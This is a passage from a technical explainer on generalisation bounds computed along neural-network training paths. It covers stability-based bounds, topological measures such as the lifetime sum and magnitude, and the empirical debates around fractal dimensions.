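Moving between the bounds in this way changes the set of hypotheses as well as J. For a given path, J = 1 gives 2β plus the average difference between the largest and smallest loss in the set at a fresh example, which can be large. At J = m the stability term is 2mβ, which does not shrink as m grows if β is of order 1/m. Useful values of J lie in between. Suppose the path has 500 steps and β is 0.000216, a value that Tuci and colleagues estimated for an image classifier. Massart's lemma, in the form they use, then bounds the Rademacher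 term by 2√(2 ln 500/J).

| J | Rademacher term | Stability term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.05 | 0.0004 | 7.05 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 125 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 2.16 | 2.26 |

Here the intermediate values give a guarantee that neither end provides, unlike the weighted average of two known bounds.

One drawback is a slower rate. At the best J, the sum is of order β^(1/3), so it shrinks like m^(−1/3) when β is of order 1/m. The theorem also holds only on average over samples and training runs, whereas the bounds of Foster and colleagues and of Dupuis and colleagues hold with high probability.

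### Estimated values for two networks

Tuci and colleagues evaluated the bound for a vision transformer with 1.2 million weights on CIFAR-100 and for GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, on a version of MNIST that represents images as graphs. They trained each network to convergence, continued for 500 steps on new data, and recorded the largest difference between test and training error along the way. To estimate β, they replaced 50 training examples, trained again and compared the two paths, with five random seeds. These are the results for batches of 64:

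| Network | Learning rate | Largest gap | Published bound | Bound at the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 0.102 | 1.044 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 0.072 | 0.685 | 0.53 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 0.055 | 0.756 | 0.56 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 0.046 | 0.478 | 0.35 |

The last column differs from the published values because the paper's formula for the best J contains (ln T)^(−1/3), where T is the number of steps, while minimising the sum gives (ln T)^(1/3). So the published values use too small a J (about 50 instead of 240 in the first row). The last column ignores the condition that J must divide m. For losses between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma is twice as strong as the form used here, and using it would lower the second row to about 0.33.

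These numbers are still estimates, because β is itself estimated. Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that their β is optimistic because they cannot check every possible example. Their algorithm also averages the change in loss over the evaluation points, although the definition requires a bound on the change at each point. An average would be enough for the proof if it included the swapped examples, but the algorithm leaves them out, even though the loss of a network that fits its training data is likely to change most on those examples.

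A proved value of β would be far larger. Tuci and colleagues show that β is at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary stability parameters of all the steps. For smooth convex problems this sum is of order T²/m, where T is the number of steps, and with 500 steps T² is 250,000.

### Measuring the shape of the path

Counting steps does not distinguish a path that hardly moves from one that wanders widely. Work that began in 2020 uses the geometry of the path instead. If the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the path grows like r^(−k) as r shrinks, then k is the path's box-counting dimension, one of several fractal dimensions. A smooth curve has dimension 1 even in a space of a million weights. Dupuis and colleagues use their main inequality to derive bounds that depend on such dimensions, with a complexity term of order √(k ln m/m).

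An actual training run visits finitely many points, and any finite set has dimension zero. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, therefore use two quantities that make sense for finite sets:

- The lifetime sum is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the points (the minimum spanning tree). In a more general form, each length is raised to a power α.
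- The magnitude counts how many points the set effectively has at a scale s. Two points at distance r have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is near 1 when they almost coincide and near 2 when they are far apart. The positive magnitude adds up only the positive weights in this count.

Their bounds contain the logarithm of one of these quantities, plus a mutual-information term for the dependence of the path on the sample. For 5,000 steps and 50,000 training examples, Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher term to 0.037 whatever the shape of the path, so geometry can improve the bound by at most that much, while the information term can be infinite. Geometry has more influence in the stability bound, because that bound divides the complexity by J instead of m.

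The experiments test how well the measures rank networks by their gap. Andreeva and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for 5,000 more steps at each combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes, usually with the Adam optimiser. The score, Ψ, is the rank correlation averaged over comparisons in which only one setting changes. Except in the last row, the distance between two networks is their mean difference in loss on the training examples.

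| Measure | ViT, CIFAR10 | Swin, CIFAR100 | GraphSAGE, MNIST | GatedGCN, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Lifetime sum | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Positive magnitude, s = √m | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Lifetime sum, distance between weights | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The new measures clearly beat the fractal dimension. But *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to be cautious about such grids. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is set before training, had a Ψ of −0.94 with the gap. Any measure that mainly reflects this ratio will therefore also have a Ψ of large absolute value. For most batch sizes, the learning rate could explain the correlation between the gap and the fractal dimension based on distances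 between weights.

Tan and colleagues also trained networks from deliberately bad starting points, which made them generalise worse. On a five-layer MNIST network and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the fractal dimension did not rise with the generalisation gap. Andreeva and colleagues reply that these conclusions rest on limited settings and that their own results "decisively demonstrate" the value of topological measures. They test a much wider range of architectures, but their main grid varies only the learning rate and the batch size, so it cannot resolve the objection. Training from bad starting points would test the lifetime sum better.

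Later work replaces the finite path with the set that training approaches in the long run. With a large learning rate, the weights may keep moving within a bounded set, called the attractor, and never settle at a point. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, bound the largest generalisation gap over this set using a "sharpness dimension". They compute it from how strongly one training step stretches or shrinks small differences in the weights in each direction, and they test it on networks up to GPT-2. They stress that the dimension is strictly smaller than the number of weights, but for a network with millions of weights, a useful bound needs a dimension well below the number of training examples.

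### Which terms one can compute

Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, fit most of these results into one template:

maxgap(H_S) ≲ √( [ complexity of H_S + information about S in H_S + ln(1/δ) ] / m ).

The survey motivates the template by stating that Nagarajan and Kolter proved any uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning. That is too strong, since their theorem concerns a constructed linear problem and two-sided bounds. The comparison of the terms is more useful. Extended to Foster and colleagues' bound, it looks like this:

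| Bound | Guarantee | Complexity of the set | Dependence on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | high probability | would need exponentially many training runs | stability, proved for some algorithms |
| Dupuis and colleagues | high probability | computable from the path | information, known for Langevin dynamics |
| Andreeva and colleagues | high probability | computable from the path | mutual information, unknown for SGD and Adam |
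| Tuci and colleagues (2025) | on average | computable from the path and fresh data | stability, estimated by training again |

Leroux and colleagues recommend the PAC-Bayes bounds to anyone with a good prior over paths. For optimisers such as Adam, where nobody can control the information term, they consider stability the only known way to get a bound. Tuci and colleagues call their bounds the first fully computable ones of this type. One can evaluate every term in the formula, but for a deep network β is estimated from a handful of repeated runs, and no theorem yet guarantees that its true value is as small as the estimate.
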